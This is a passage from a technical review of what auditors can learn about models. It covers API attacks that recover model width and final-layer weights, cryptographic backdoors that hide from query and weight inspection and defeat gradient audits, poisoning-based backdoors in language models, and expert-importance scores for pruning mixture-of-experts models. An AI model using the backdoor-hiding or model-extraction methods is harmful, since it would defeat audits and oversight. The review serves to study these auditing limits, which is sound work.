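In 2024, two groups learned precise facts about commercial language models through their APIs. Both used the model's last step, which multiplies the final activation a, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W to get the token scores. Because every score is a weighted sum of the same h numbers, the possible lists of scores span at most h dimensions, however many tokens there are. The number of dimensions they span indicates h, the model's width.

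In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered each model's final matrix, up to a linear transformation, for under $20 in total. They found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo as well, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They did not extract those models' final matrices.

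The linear transformation limits what the matrices reveal. Carlini and colleagues recovered W·G, where G is an unknown invertible matrix of h × h numbers. Since

(W·G)(G⁻¹a) = W·a,

the scores are the same whatever G is. They proved that nobody can recover W exactly from the scores of a transformer with a residual stream. Each number in G⁻¹a can mix all the numbers in a, so the result doesn't show what any single entry of the final activation contributes.

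An outsider with the complete scores could still train a linear probe on the final activation, because G doesn't affect which classes a weighted sum can separate. The outsider would learn nothing from this about particular attention heads or neurons in earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method beyond one layer. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the layer it recovers has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total.

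A test by Carlini and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, an open model, illustrates the identifiability argument. The model has a width of 768, but their method returned 757. They traced the difference to the model's final activations, which effectively use only 757 dimensions. The outputs therefore revealed the number of dimensions the function uses, which can be smaller than the network's width.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, the other group (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their raw estimate of its width was between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. They then inferred about 7 billion active parameters by comparing the width with those of open models. This inference is much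 weaker, and they note that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more parameters in total. They also suggest using the space of possible scores to identify which model produced an output.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers about their attacks before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. The attacks combined log-probabilities with the logit bias, an option that lets callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities. This made the attacks more expensive but not impossible, because Carlini and colleagues could also recover scores using the logit bias alone. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that would work without the logit bias.

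### Planted behaviour that queries cannot find

Queries can also fail to distinguish networks that compute different functions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest trainer who plants a backdoor in a classifier. Anyone with a secret key can then change an input slightly to get the answer they want. For example, a bank's loan classifier might approve any application after small changes to the requested amount.

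A trainer can build such a backdoor with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a circuit that runs alongside the original classifier, treats part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. If exactly one 128-bit string is valid for each message, random guesses succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

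If one-way functions exist, no efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even with a cleverer strategy than guessing. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and cryptographers generally assume that they exist.

Even an auditor with the weights can't find an input with a valid signature, but they might notice the checking circuit, which this construction doesn't try to hide. Standard attribution probably wouldn't identify the circuit, because it rejects the signature on every input the auditor can find, so removing it changes nothing. Activation patching needs an input with a valid signature to copy from, which the auditor doesn't have. But an auditor who suspected the circuit could overwrite its output and see the model's answer change.

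#### Backdoors that survive white-box inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that access to the weights is not always enough to detect a dishonest trainer's tampering. They study networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output weights. The dishonest trainer draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A version for ReLU networks relies on a different hard problem, sparse PCA.

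In the lattice version, the secret key flips the sign of every hidden unit, so the backdoor has no separate circuit for an auditor to find. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive if training then adjusted the first layer too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a white-box result for deeper networks.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can convert a network into one that computes the same function but has zero gradient for every weight, whatever loss the analyst chooses. The new network has one more layer and enough redundancy that changing any single weight does not affect its output. This extends the earlier problem, in which two components back each other up, to a whole network. A dishonest developer could therefore give auditors the real weights, and the auditors would learn nothing from the weights'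 gradients. The theorem doesn't cover gradients with respect to activations.

#### When a defender can recover the rule

These results depend on how the backdoor gets into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant a trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

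Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on whether the number at a secret position in a list of 16 was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on 16 secret numbers instead, both sides did no better than guessing.

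The defender still needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and white-box access does not guarantee finding them. In another experiment, the defender searched for likely triggers by running an existing method on the backdoored model's weights. When the backdoor required three to eight secret strings to appear together, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. The defender did not inspect the backdoored weights in the main experiments, so those results are better evidence for the value of known triggers than for the value of white-box access.

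### What would have to hold for a large deployed model

For queries to identify the important components of a large language model, several conditions would have to hold together.

| Requirement | Where researchers have met it | Large model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider knows the architecture | Small test networks | Developers often keep it secret |
| Networks with the same function differ only in order and scale | ReLU networks without duplicate or cancelling units | Nobody has shown this, and the final layer also allows a linear transformation |
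| The outsider can make tiny changes to the input | Networks that take continuous numbers | A text API accepts only whole tokens |
| Outputs are precise and repeatable | Networks with 64-bit arithmetic | Precision is lower, and many APIs return only sampled text |
| The recovery method works at the model's size | Networks with up to about a million weights, partly with assistance | Models have billions of weights, plus attention and other features that the methods can't handle |

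In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave most of these reasons why methods for ReLU networks don't work on commercial language models. The limits on precision and size still apply. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the polynomial-time methods don't work even on its own convolutional image networks, which are larger and use 16-bit arithmetic.

The outsider would also have to query a single, unchanging network. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware.

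Better algorithms or a less restrictive API could help with precision, size and input changes. But if several networks fit the same outputs and different components matter in each, neither would show which components matter in the actual model. To rule out that possibility, someone using the API would need information about the network beyond its outputs.

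## Does a frequently used expert network matter more?

The simplest internal information a provider could release about a mixture-of-experts model is routing frequency, meaning how often the router picks each expert network. With open models, researchers can test whether frequency indicates importance by removing expert networks and measuring how much worse the model becomes.

Researchers mostly test how much each expert network matters in order to save memory. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) explains that the expert networks in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hold 90% of the model's parameters. Each token uses only 3% of those expert parameters, but all of them have to stay in memory.

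### One token in a mixture-of-experts layer

When a token reaches the layer, the router computes one score for each expert network, keeps the k highest scores and applies softmax to them. The results are gate weights, which add up to 1. With four expert networks, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, only the first two networks run. Their gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If fⱼ is the output of expert network j and gⱼ is its gate weight, the layer's output is

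y = Σ gⱼfⱼ = 0.73 f₁ + 0.27 f₂.

If an analyst removes the first network, the router selects the second and third instead, and the output becomes 0.73 f₂ + 0.27 f₃. The damage therefore depends on both the removed network and its replacement.

Routing frequency also reflects how developers trained the router, since they usually want to spread the work evenly. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3 balances the load. The router uses a bias for each expert network when it picks networks, but not when it computes gate weights. During training, the bias goes up if the network has too little work and down if it has too much. A network can therefore run often partly because of its bias and still receive small gate weights.

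### Scoring an expert network

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, put most of the common importance scores into one family:

Sⱼ(b, α, β) = (1 / Nⱼᵇ) Σ gⱼ^α ‖fⱼ‖^β.

The sum runs over the Nⱼ tokens that the router sends to network j, and ‖fⱼ‖ is the length (norm) of the network's output. The exponents α and β set how strongly the gate weight and the output's length affect the score. The score is a total when b = 0, so frequent use raises it, and an average over those tokens when b = 1.

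Setting all three numbers to 0 gives plain frequency, Nⱼ. The summed output norm is Σ‖fⱼ‖. Setting all three to 1 gives REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REAP the Experts*:

REAPⱼ = (1 / Nⱼ) Σ gⱼ‖fⱼ‖.

They average over routed tokens so that the score doesn't penalise specialists, which run rarely but contribute a lot when they do.

Suppose expert network A handles 40% of tokens, always with a gate weight of 0.2 and an output of length 0.5, so its contribution to each of those tokens, gⱼ‖fⱼ‖, is 0.1. Network B handles 1% of tokens, always with a gate weight of 0.5 and an output of length 10, so its contribution to each is 5. The table divides the totals by the number of tokens in the whole text.

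| Score | (b, α, β) | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.01 | A |
| Summed output norm | (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Summed contribution | (0, 1, 1) | 0.04 | 0.05 | B |
| Mean output norm | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 10 | B |
| REAP | (1, 1, 1) | 0.1 | 5 | B |

A and B contribute about the same amount in total, because A runs 40 times as often but B contributes 50 times as much per use. Removing A would change many tokens slightly, while only a few would change if B were removed, but by a lot. Someone who cares about average performance could reasonably treat them as equals, but someone who cares about the rare tokens that B handles should rank B first.

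These scores don't use gradients. To first order, removing a contribution gⱼfⱼ changes a result M by −∇M · gⱼfⱼ, where ∇M is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The size of this change is at most ‖∇M‖ × gⱼ‖fⱼ‖. REAP and the summed contribution measure only the second factor, gⱼ‖fⱼ‖, so a large output would score high even if it had little effect on M. They also leave out the replacement network.

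Ignoring the replacement seems to matter little for the layer's output. Liu and colleagues ranked expert networks in two ways, by summed contribution and by the exact change in the layer's output after rerouting, using about half a million tokens of web text. For most of their four models, the two rankings agreed on around 95% or more of the networks to remove, and agreement never fell below about 85%. This comparison doesn't cover the effect on the model's final answers, because measuring that requires removing the networks.

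### Removing the lowest-scoring networks

Lasby and colleagues did this without retraining. They ran each model on sample text, called calibration text, to compute the scores, then removed the lowest-scoring 25% or 50% of expert networks in every layer. The table shows average percentage scores on coding or mathematics tests.

| Model and test | Removed | Unpruned | Frequency | Summed output norm | REAP |
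|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, code | 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, code | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2, code | 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 50% | 88.2 | 61.3 | 80.9 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, code | 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 50% | 88.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 85.7 |

The largest models give the clearest evidence against frequency. Qwen3-Coder-480B could hardly write a working program after losing the half of its experts it used least, but it lost less than two points when REAP was used to select the half to remove. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the full model solved 54.0% of the problems, the model pruned with REAP solved 52.2%, and the model pruned by frequency solved none. Lasby and colleagues ran the larger models with only one random seed, but noise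 is very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

In Qwen3-Coder, frequency fails mostly because it treats every use of an expert as equally large. The summed output norm also increases with frequent use and differs only in counting the size of each output. That difference alone raises the model's score from 1.0% to 58.0%, so these results don't show that frequency itself is misleading. Switching to REAP, which removes the advantage for frequent use and adds gate weights, gains another 3.9 points.

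On mathematics with Qwen3-30B, all three scores do about equally well. Frequency can therefore be good enough for some models and tasks.

### How the choice of text changes the ranking

How often a model uses an expert network depends on the text it processes. To isolate this effect, Liu and colleagues made two pruned versions of a Qwen3-30B model, each with 25% of the expert networks removed. They scored the experts on general web text for one version and on code for the other. They tested both on EvalPlus, a set of programming problems on which the unpruned model scored 87.1%.

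| Score | After scoring on web text | After scoring on code |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| Summed output norm | 0.1 | 86.4 |
| REAP | 59.9 | 85.2 |
| Mean output norm | 86.8 | 87.1 |

On web text, the result is 0.1% with the summed output norm and 86.8% with the mean, and the two scores differ only in that the sum also counts how often a network is used. The networks this model needs for programming seem to run rarely on web text but produce large outputs when they do. They run often on code, so they are kept whichever score is used.

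The model pruned by web-text frequency still did well on other tasks. It scored 90.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 92.3% for the full model. In creative writing it scored 63.2, compared with 57.0 for the model pruned by mean output norm. An auditor who tested only these abilities would have concluded that the removed networks hardly mattered.

Mean output norm does not work in every case either. When networks were scored on web text, it or its squared version had the best overall average on all four models in the study. But on OLMoE, a smaller model, programming performance fell from 34.1% to 0.9% or less whichever scoring method Liu and colleagues used. When they removed half of Qwen3-30B's networks after scoring on code, the summed contribution, which counts frequency, did slightly better than the mean output norm (85.5% against 85.0%). They recommend dropping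 frequency when the future task is unknown and keeping it when the calibration text matches the task.

Chen and Yao's measurements help explain this advice. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 expert networks, they listed the 64 that ran most often on Wikipedia text and the 64 that ran most often on code. The two lists shared 16.4% of their members on average, while random lists would share 25%. The half of the networks used most on Wikipedia text received only 38.0% of the routing on code, while a random half would receive 50% on average. Ranking networks by how often they run on one kind of text can therefore be worse than choosing at random when the model is used on another kind.

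However, the router's choice for an individual token matters a great deal. Chen and Yao kept eight networks running per token but changed how the model selected or weighted them, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Giving all eight the same gate weight raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.6 to 10.0, and picking eight at random raised it to 117. A frequency count records how often the router chose each network, but not for which tokens.

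### What rarely used networks contribute

He and colleagues tested two models on seven sets of mathematics problems, using only each model's most active expert networks. Keeping the most active 24 of the 32 networks in each layer of GPT-OSS-20B reduced its average score from 77.9% to 64.5%. Keeping the most active 48 of the 64 in each layer of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite reduced its average score from 79.7% to 69.4%. He and colleagues conclude that rarely active networks hold knowledge the model needs.

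Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. They kept all 32 networks in GPT-OSS-20B but ran three per token instead of four, which removes a quarter of all uses, and the score fell only to 76.0%. Removing the least active quarter of the networks affects at most a quarter of all uses, yet it lowered the score by seven times as many points. The comparison isn't exact, because running three networks drops the one with the lowest gate weight for each token, whereas a rarely used network can have a high weight on the tokens it handles.

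When He and colleagues chose the 48 DeepSeek networks by average output size instead of frequency, the score was almost the same, at 70.0%, so the experiment doesn't show that output size is a better guide. Their size measure averages over all tokens, so a network that seldom runs still gets a low value. They did not try averaging only over the tokens routed to each network, as REAP does. They also didn't remove networks at random, which would have shown whether the least active ones matter less than the rest.

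### Frequency combined with similarity

*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes a random baseline and finds more support for frequency as a sign of an expert network's importance. The table shows the results after removing half of the expert networks from two models. The general tests cover reading, common sense and factual knowledge.

| Model and tests | Unpruned | Random | Frequency | REAP |
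|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 28.5 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general | 59.3 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 79.9 | 10.9 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, general | 77.3 | 48.2 | 29.4 | 55.9 |

On mathematics, ranking experts by frequency works far better than random choice in both models, and it beats REAP in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On general tests in Qwen3-30B, it does much worse than random choice. The calibration text probably accounts for much of this difference. Wang and colleagues computed the mathematics scores on similar mathematics problems but used web text for the general tests, which include exam questions in English and Chinese.

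Their main proposal is to choose a set of networks whose outputs together can stand in for those of all the others. One version, PEEP, represents each network by its average output μᵢ and looks for a set S that keeps

Σ wᵢ ‖μᵢ − P_S μᵢ‖²

small. P_S μᵢ is the closest that any weighted sum of the kept networks' average outputs can come to μᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the network's frequency by default. A frequently used network can therefore go if the others can reproduce its average output, while a rarely used one can stay because its output is unusual. Frequency determines how much each reproduction error counts.

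Wang and colleagues tested how much frequency contributes by making all the weights equal. With half of Qwen3-30B's networks removed, PEEP averaged 46.1% over all tasks with equal weights and 57.1% with frequency weights. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the averages were 29.8% and 30.5%, respectively. They call frequency an effective "prior", meaning a useful starting estimate of importance, but the evidence for this comes mostly from Qwen3-30B.

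This finding is compatible with He and colleagues' result, because losing a quarter of the least-used networks can still do serious damage even if, as Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests show, those networks matter less than average when the text matches the task. He and colleagues also used frequency as their only criterion, whereas Wang and colleagues combined it with a measure of similarity. The damage also depends on the model. Lasby and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of Qwen3-30B's 128 networks per layer with no loss on mathematics (88.8% against 88.7%). Having more and smaller networks may make more of them replaceable, but nobody has tested this explanation separately from the other differences between the models.

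### Expert networks that run together

Because several networks run for each token, removing two that often run together may do more damage than you would predict by adding their separate scores. HOPE, the method in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), accounts for such pairs. For each token, it adds up the contributions of the removed networks that would have run and squares the total. If two removed networks contribute 2 and 3 to different tokens, the squares add up to 2² + 3² = 13. If they contribute to the same token, the result is (2 + 3)² = 25, which is 12 higher because of the interaction between them.

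HOPE stores these products in a matrix F for each layer. The entry for networks i and j is the average of gᵢ‖fᵢ‖ × gⱼ‖fⱼ‖ over the tokens for which both run. A standard solver then finds a set of networks to remove whose entries in F have a low total. Without the entries for pairs, the method in practice picks the same networks as REAP. In GLM-4.5-Air, the entries for pairs were on average 33% as large as those for single networks, and there are many more pairs than single networks.

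Tseng and colleagues compared five pruning methods on three models, with two calibration texts and up to six pruning ratios. Across the 54 conditions, HOPE had the best average rank, 2.07, and pruning by frequency of use came last in 43. HOPE's advantage was larger when 40% or 50% of the expert networks were removed, with an average rank of 1.58 against 2.42 for REAP. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder software engineering test, HOPE beat REAP by an average of 2.8 points at high pruning ratios.

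These results show that recording which networks run together improves pruning, but F is a limited measure of interaction. It uses only the lengths of the outputs, so it doesn't distinguish two networks whose outputs cancel each other from two whose outputs reinforce each other. It also misses a network that normally stays inactive and takes over when another is removed, because the two never run on the same token. Pair scores, like single-component tests, can therefore miss the importance of redundant networks. Tseng and colleagues prove their error bound for an average over all tokens, but their experiments average only over the tokens a pair shares, which the proof doesn't cover.

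### What access each score needs

An analyst can compute all of these scores from forward passes over the calibration text, without gradients, but most require access to activations.

| Measure | What the analyst must record or do | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Record which networks the router picks for each token | A routing log is enough |
| Summed or mean output norm | Also record the length of each active network's output | Read access to activations |
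| REAP, summed contribution and HOPE | Also record the gate weights | Read access to activations |
| PEEP | Record the outputs of all networks, including those that the router didn't pick | Ability to run chosen parts of the model |
| Loss after removal | Remove networks and test the model again | Ability to change the model |

An ordinary API provides none of these quantities, because neither text nor log-probabilities show which expert networks ran. Anyone with enough hardware can compute them all for a model with open weights, such as gpt-oss.

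If a provider offered routing logs, their value would depend on whose requests they covered. Totals for all customers would probably resemble the web-text scores, which ranked the networks that Qwen3-30B needs for programming among the least important. An auditor who could get logs for chosen requests could count how often the model used each network on a particular task, such as medical advice. In Qwen3-30B, removing a quarter of the networks, chosen by how often the model used them on code, lowered programming performance by only 0.9 points. But the auditor would need a way to remove networks from the audited model to check whether the same holds there.

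## In a system of several models, does routing frequency show which model matters?

Engmann, Adriano and Giese, in *From Observation to Intervention*, question whether routing statistics inside one mixture-of-experts model can predict the effect of removing part of it. The same doubt applies to counts of calls to whole models, although these calls are easier to count than uses of an expert network because each one usually appears in a log or on a bill.

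Ghosh and colleagues compared routing, gradients and masking in a ten-member system, and called the comparison INFORM. They ran it on the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

### How the orchestrator picks a member

BERT, an older and much smaller language model, encodes each member's first 30 tokens (512 in an earlier version of the paper) as a list of 768 numbers, hᵢ for member i. BERT is frozen, so training changes only the small network that takes the ten lists as input.

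This network first computes a 10 × 10 transition matrix C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the weight for handing over from member i to member j:

Cᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( Q(hᵢ)·K(hⱼ)/√d + λ·cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) ).

Q and K are learned transformations that produce lists of d numbers, and their product measures how well j would follow i. The cosine measures how similar the two texts are, and λ is a learned weight. Because the softmax runs over j, each row of C sums to 1. With three members, C could look like this:

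| From | To member 1 | To member 2 | To member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Member 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A member's *routing mass* is the total weight it receives from the others, which is the sum of its column, excluding the diagonal entry. Member 2 has a routing mass of 1.6, and members 1 and 3 have 0.4 each. Ghosh and colleagues call a member with a high routing mass an interaction hub.

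A second softmax then turns one score per member into the probability of selecting that member. The score is

zᵢ = sᵢ + φᵢ + ½ Σⱼ (Cᵢⱼ + Cⱼᵢ) − γt,

where sᵢ is a number computed from the encoded input, φᵢ is a constant that training learns for each member, and γt penalises long sequences. The row sum Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ is 1 for everyone, so only the columns make a difference. In the example, the columns add 1 to member 2's score and 0.25 to each of the others, which makes member 2 about 2.1 times as probable (e⁰·⁷⁵) if everything else is equal. Routing mass therefore feeds directly into selection, and a gradient of the selection probability runs partly through C. The two measures that INFORM compares are not independent.

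The design of the training also shapes C and is partly responsible for the hubs. One term in the training objective rewards hand-overs between members whose outputs resemble those of gpt-oss-20b, the teacher model. Another pushes C towards symmetry. In a fully symmetric C, every column would sum to 1, as the rows do, so there would be hardly any hubs, but this term has a small weight and hubs still form. A schedule also lowers the number of active members from ten to one during training. Ghosh and colleagues found that weight concentrates on a few members before the hand-over decisions become confident, and they attribute this concentration to the schedule.

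### Routing mass is not a count of calls

The paper often describes members with a high routing mass as frequently selected, but mass and frequency can differ. Routing mass counts every row equally, including the rows of members that the system rarely reaches. If the orchestrator in the example sent every request to member 1 and stopped there, member 2 would still have the highest routing mass even though it would never run.

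A true count of calls can also be uninformative. MetaGPT, a framework with fixed roles such as engineer and architect, calls each of its five roles once per task, so all five have the same frequency whatever they contribute. Ghosh and colleagues gave the same roles to their own orchestrator, which averaged 1.44 calls per HumanEval task and solved slightly more tasks than MetaGPT (87.1% against 85.9%), so at least some of MetaGPT's calls were probably unnecessary.

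Duplicate members cause another problem. The paper's table of settings lists members 1, 7 and 10 as the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, at the same temperature of 0.000008. At that temperature a model almost always writes its most probable token, so the three should produce the same text and have the same encoding. Yet after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) on HumanEval, the orchestrator's probabilities of starting with them were 0.064, 0.003 and 0.128. If the settings are right, this forty-fold difference between copies can't come from their output. By the fifth epoch the probabilities were closer, at 0.065, 0.055 and 0.044.

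Copies of a model also split routing weight between them. Suppose a member gives 60% of its routing weight to text that all three copies wrote, and 30% to another member's text. Each copy receives 20% and ranks below that other member, even though the copies' text received the most weight.

The settings are uncertain because the paper describes its ten members in three conflicting ways. The text gives one temperature for each model family, which would leave only three distinct configurations. A table of individual scores lists ten different combinations of model and temperature, including four DeepSeek members, but the table of settings lists only three DeepSeek members. Nobody can confidently interpret a ranking of the members until this is resolved.

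### What the gradient score measures

The gradient score is the length of the gradient of log P(i) with respect to hᵢ. The paper averages this score over inputs and steps and calls the result intrinsic importance. The published title uses "Intrinsic Importance" in place of an earlier version's "Causal Importance". The new term is better because the score reflects only influence on routing.

The score covers only the tokens that the orchestrator reads. Suppose those tokens are a stock phrase that a member puts at the start of every answer, before any useful content. Rewording the phrase could then change the selection, even though the useful content has no effect on it.

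The softmax also shrinks the gradient for members that the orchestrator selects with high probability. The derivative of log P(i) with respect to member i's own score zᵢ is 1 − P(i), which is 0.05 at a selection probability of 0.95 and 0.8 at 0.2. If the texts of two members with these probabilities affect their own scores equally, the less probable member can get a gradient up to 16 times as long, ignoring effects through other members' scores. Some members that are often selected but appear to have little influence may therefore be ones that the orchestrator selects with high probability. Elsewhere the paper describes taking the gradient of zᵢ, before the softmax, which would remove this factor and affect the central comparison.

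The gradient ranking seems fairly stable when the encoder changes. In a smaller experiment, replacing BERT with a newer encoder, DeBERTaV3-large, gave a rank correlation of 0.87 with the original ranking. Changing how BERT's activations are combined into one list gave correlations of 0.84 and 0.95. This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it could still be a poor guide to which member matters for the answer.

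### Do the two rankings agree?

For each benchmark and epoch, Ghosh and colleagues ranked the ten members by routing mass and by gradient score, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
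| GSM8K | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| HumanEval | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

In the last epoch, the rankings by routing mass and gradient score agreed on the order of 30 of the 45 pairs of members on GSM8K, and 26 on each of MMLU and HumanEval. By chance, they would agree on 22 or 23. Using routing mass to guess which of two members had the higher gradient score would often give the wrong answer.

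Ghosh and colleagues conclude that routing frequency is not a reliable proxy for a member's importance. The estimated correlations are low, but with only ten members, the data fit a moderately strong relationship as well as a weak one. An observed correlation of 0.43, for example, is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.8. An observed correlation has to be about 0.65 or more to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only one of the fifteen correlations is that high, in the second epoch on MMLU, and one such result in fifteen tests could easily be chance. All fifteen are positive, but successive epochs come from the same training run, so they aren't fifteen independent pieces of evidence for a positive relationship.

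Ghosh and colleagues also tried ten members of different sizes, drawn from LLaMA-3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. The gap between the measures looked wider there, with routing mass clustered on a few members and gradient scores spread over many more of them than in the main system.

### Removing a member

Removing a member tests more directly whether the system needs it. Ghosh and colleagues masked the member with the highest gradient score and measured how much the probabilities changed, both for the first member the orchestrator selects and for hand-overs between members. In a separate test, they masked the member with the highest routing mass. The table gives the average KL divergence over the five epochs, with p-values for the difference between the two kinds of masking.

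| Benchmark | First selection, top gradient masked | Hand-overs, top gradient masked | Hand-overs, top mass masked | p, paired t-test | p, Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.91 | 1.38 | 0.11 | 0.0065 | 0.0625 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | 2.37 | 1.40 | 0.267 | 0.3125 |
| HumanEval | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.022 | 0.0625 |

On GSM8K, masking the member selected by gradient disturbed the hand-overs far more than masking the member with the highest routing mass. On HumanEval, the result was reversed. On MMLU, the gradient did better on average, but the effect of masking the highest-mass member varied so much between epochs (a standard deviation of 1.76 around a mean of 1.40) that the averages are weak evidence.

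This result is weaker than the claim in the abstract of the paper's earlier version, that masking intrinsically important members causes a disproportionate collapse compared with masking frequently selected ones. The appendix says the result depends on the task, which fits the numbers better.

#### How much the statistics can show

The Wilcoxon test gives the probability of paired differences at least as extreme in sign and size as those observed, if the two kinds of masking were equally disruptive. Five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and the two most extreme have a combined probability of 2/32 = 0.0625, so the test could not have reached the 5% level. The p-values for GSM8K and HumanEval are the lowest possible, which means that the differences had the same sign in all five epochs on each benchmark, but the sign on one benchmark was the opposite of the sign on the other.

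The t-test can give smaller p-values because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed. Both tests treat the five epochs as independent, but the epochs are stages of one orchestrator's training. If the first epoch happened to settle on an unusual hub, the later ones would probably inherit it. Finding out whether the GSM8K result is typical would require training several orchestrators from different random starting points and comparing the final versions.

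Averaging over epochs also mixes poorly trained orchestrators with the finished one, but a user of the finished system needs to know which members matter to that version. Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy after each epoch for a smaller three-member system. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 94.0%, but it didn't pass the 90.0% that DeepSeek-R1 8B scores on its own until the last epoch. On MMLU, the system also beat its best member only in the fifth epoch. According to the paper, the disruption from masking peaks in the middle of training and then declines as other members compensate.

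#### What a divergence means for the answers

The size of a divergence has no obvious practical meaning. If masking simply deletes a member with selection probability p and scales up the rest, the divergence of the new probabilities from the old is

log(1/(1 − p)).

A value of 1.38 then corresponds to deleting a member with 75% of the probability, and 0.11 to deleting one with 10%. A member that the orchestrator used often would produce a large divergence even if another member could replace it perfectly. If the divergence is measured in the other direction, it is infinite unless the software replaces the deleted member's zero probability with a tiny number, and the choice of that number affects the result.

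Accuracy is a better test of whether a member matters to users. Ghosh and colleagues report that masking the member with the highest gradient score lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K and by 5.8 and 3.4 points on the other two benchmarks. These losses are modest for the member that the gradient score ranks as most important.

The GSM8K figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Accuracy after masking was 70.9%, which implies 73.2% before masking, but the finished three-member system scored 94.0%, and two of its members scored about 90% alone. The other two losses fit that system's final accuracy. If they were measured on that system, masking removed one of three members, a much larger intervention than removing one of ten.

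The comparison between masking by gradient and masking by mass measures only routing divergence, so it doesn't show which kind of masking would cause more wrong answers. On MMLU, the Llama members alone answer about 34% of questions correctly, while the Qwen and DeepSeek members answer about 78%. An orchestrator could be very sensitive to a Llama member's text because that text helps it avoid choosing that member. Masking the member would then change the routing a lot but have little effect on accuracy.

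Other experiments connect routing to accuracy. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced C with a matrix that gives every successor the same weight, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, most on MMLU. When they fixed the order of members for every request, the largest drop was on HumanEval. Routing by C alone worked well on GSM8K but lagged on the other two. These results show that the orchestrator's learned choices are useful, but the experiments tested the routing policy as a whole, so they don't show which member matters most.

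### Changing the prompt

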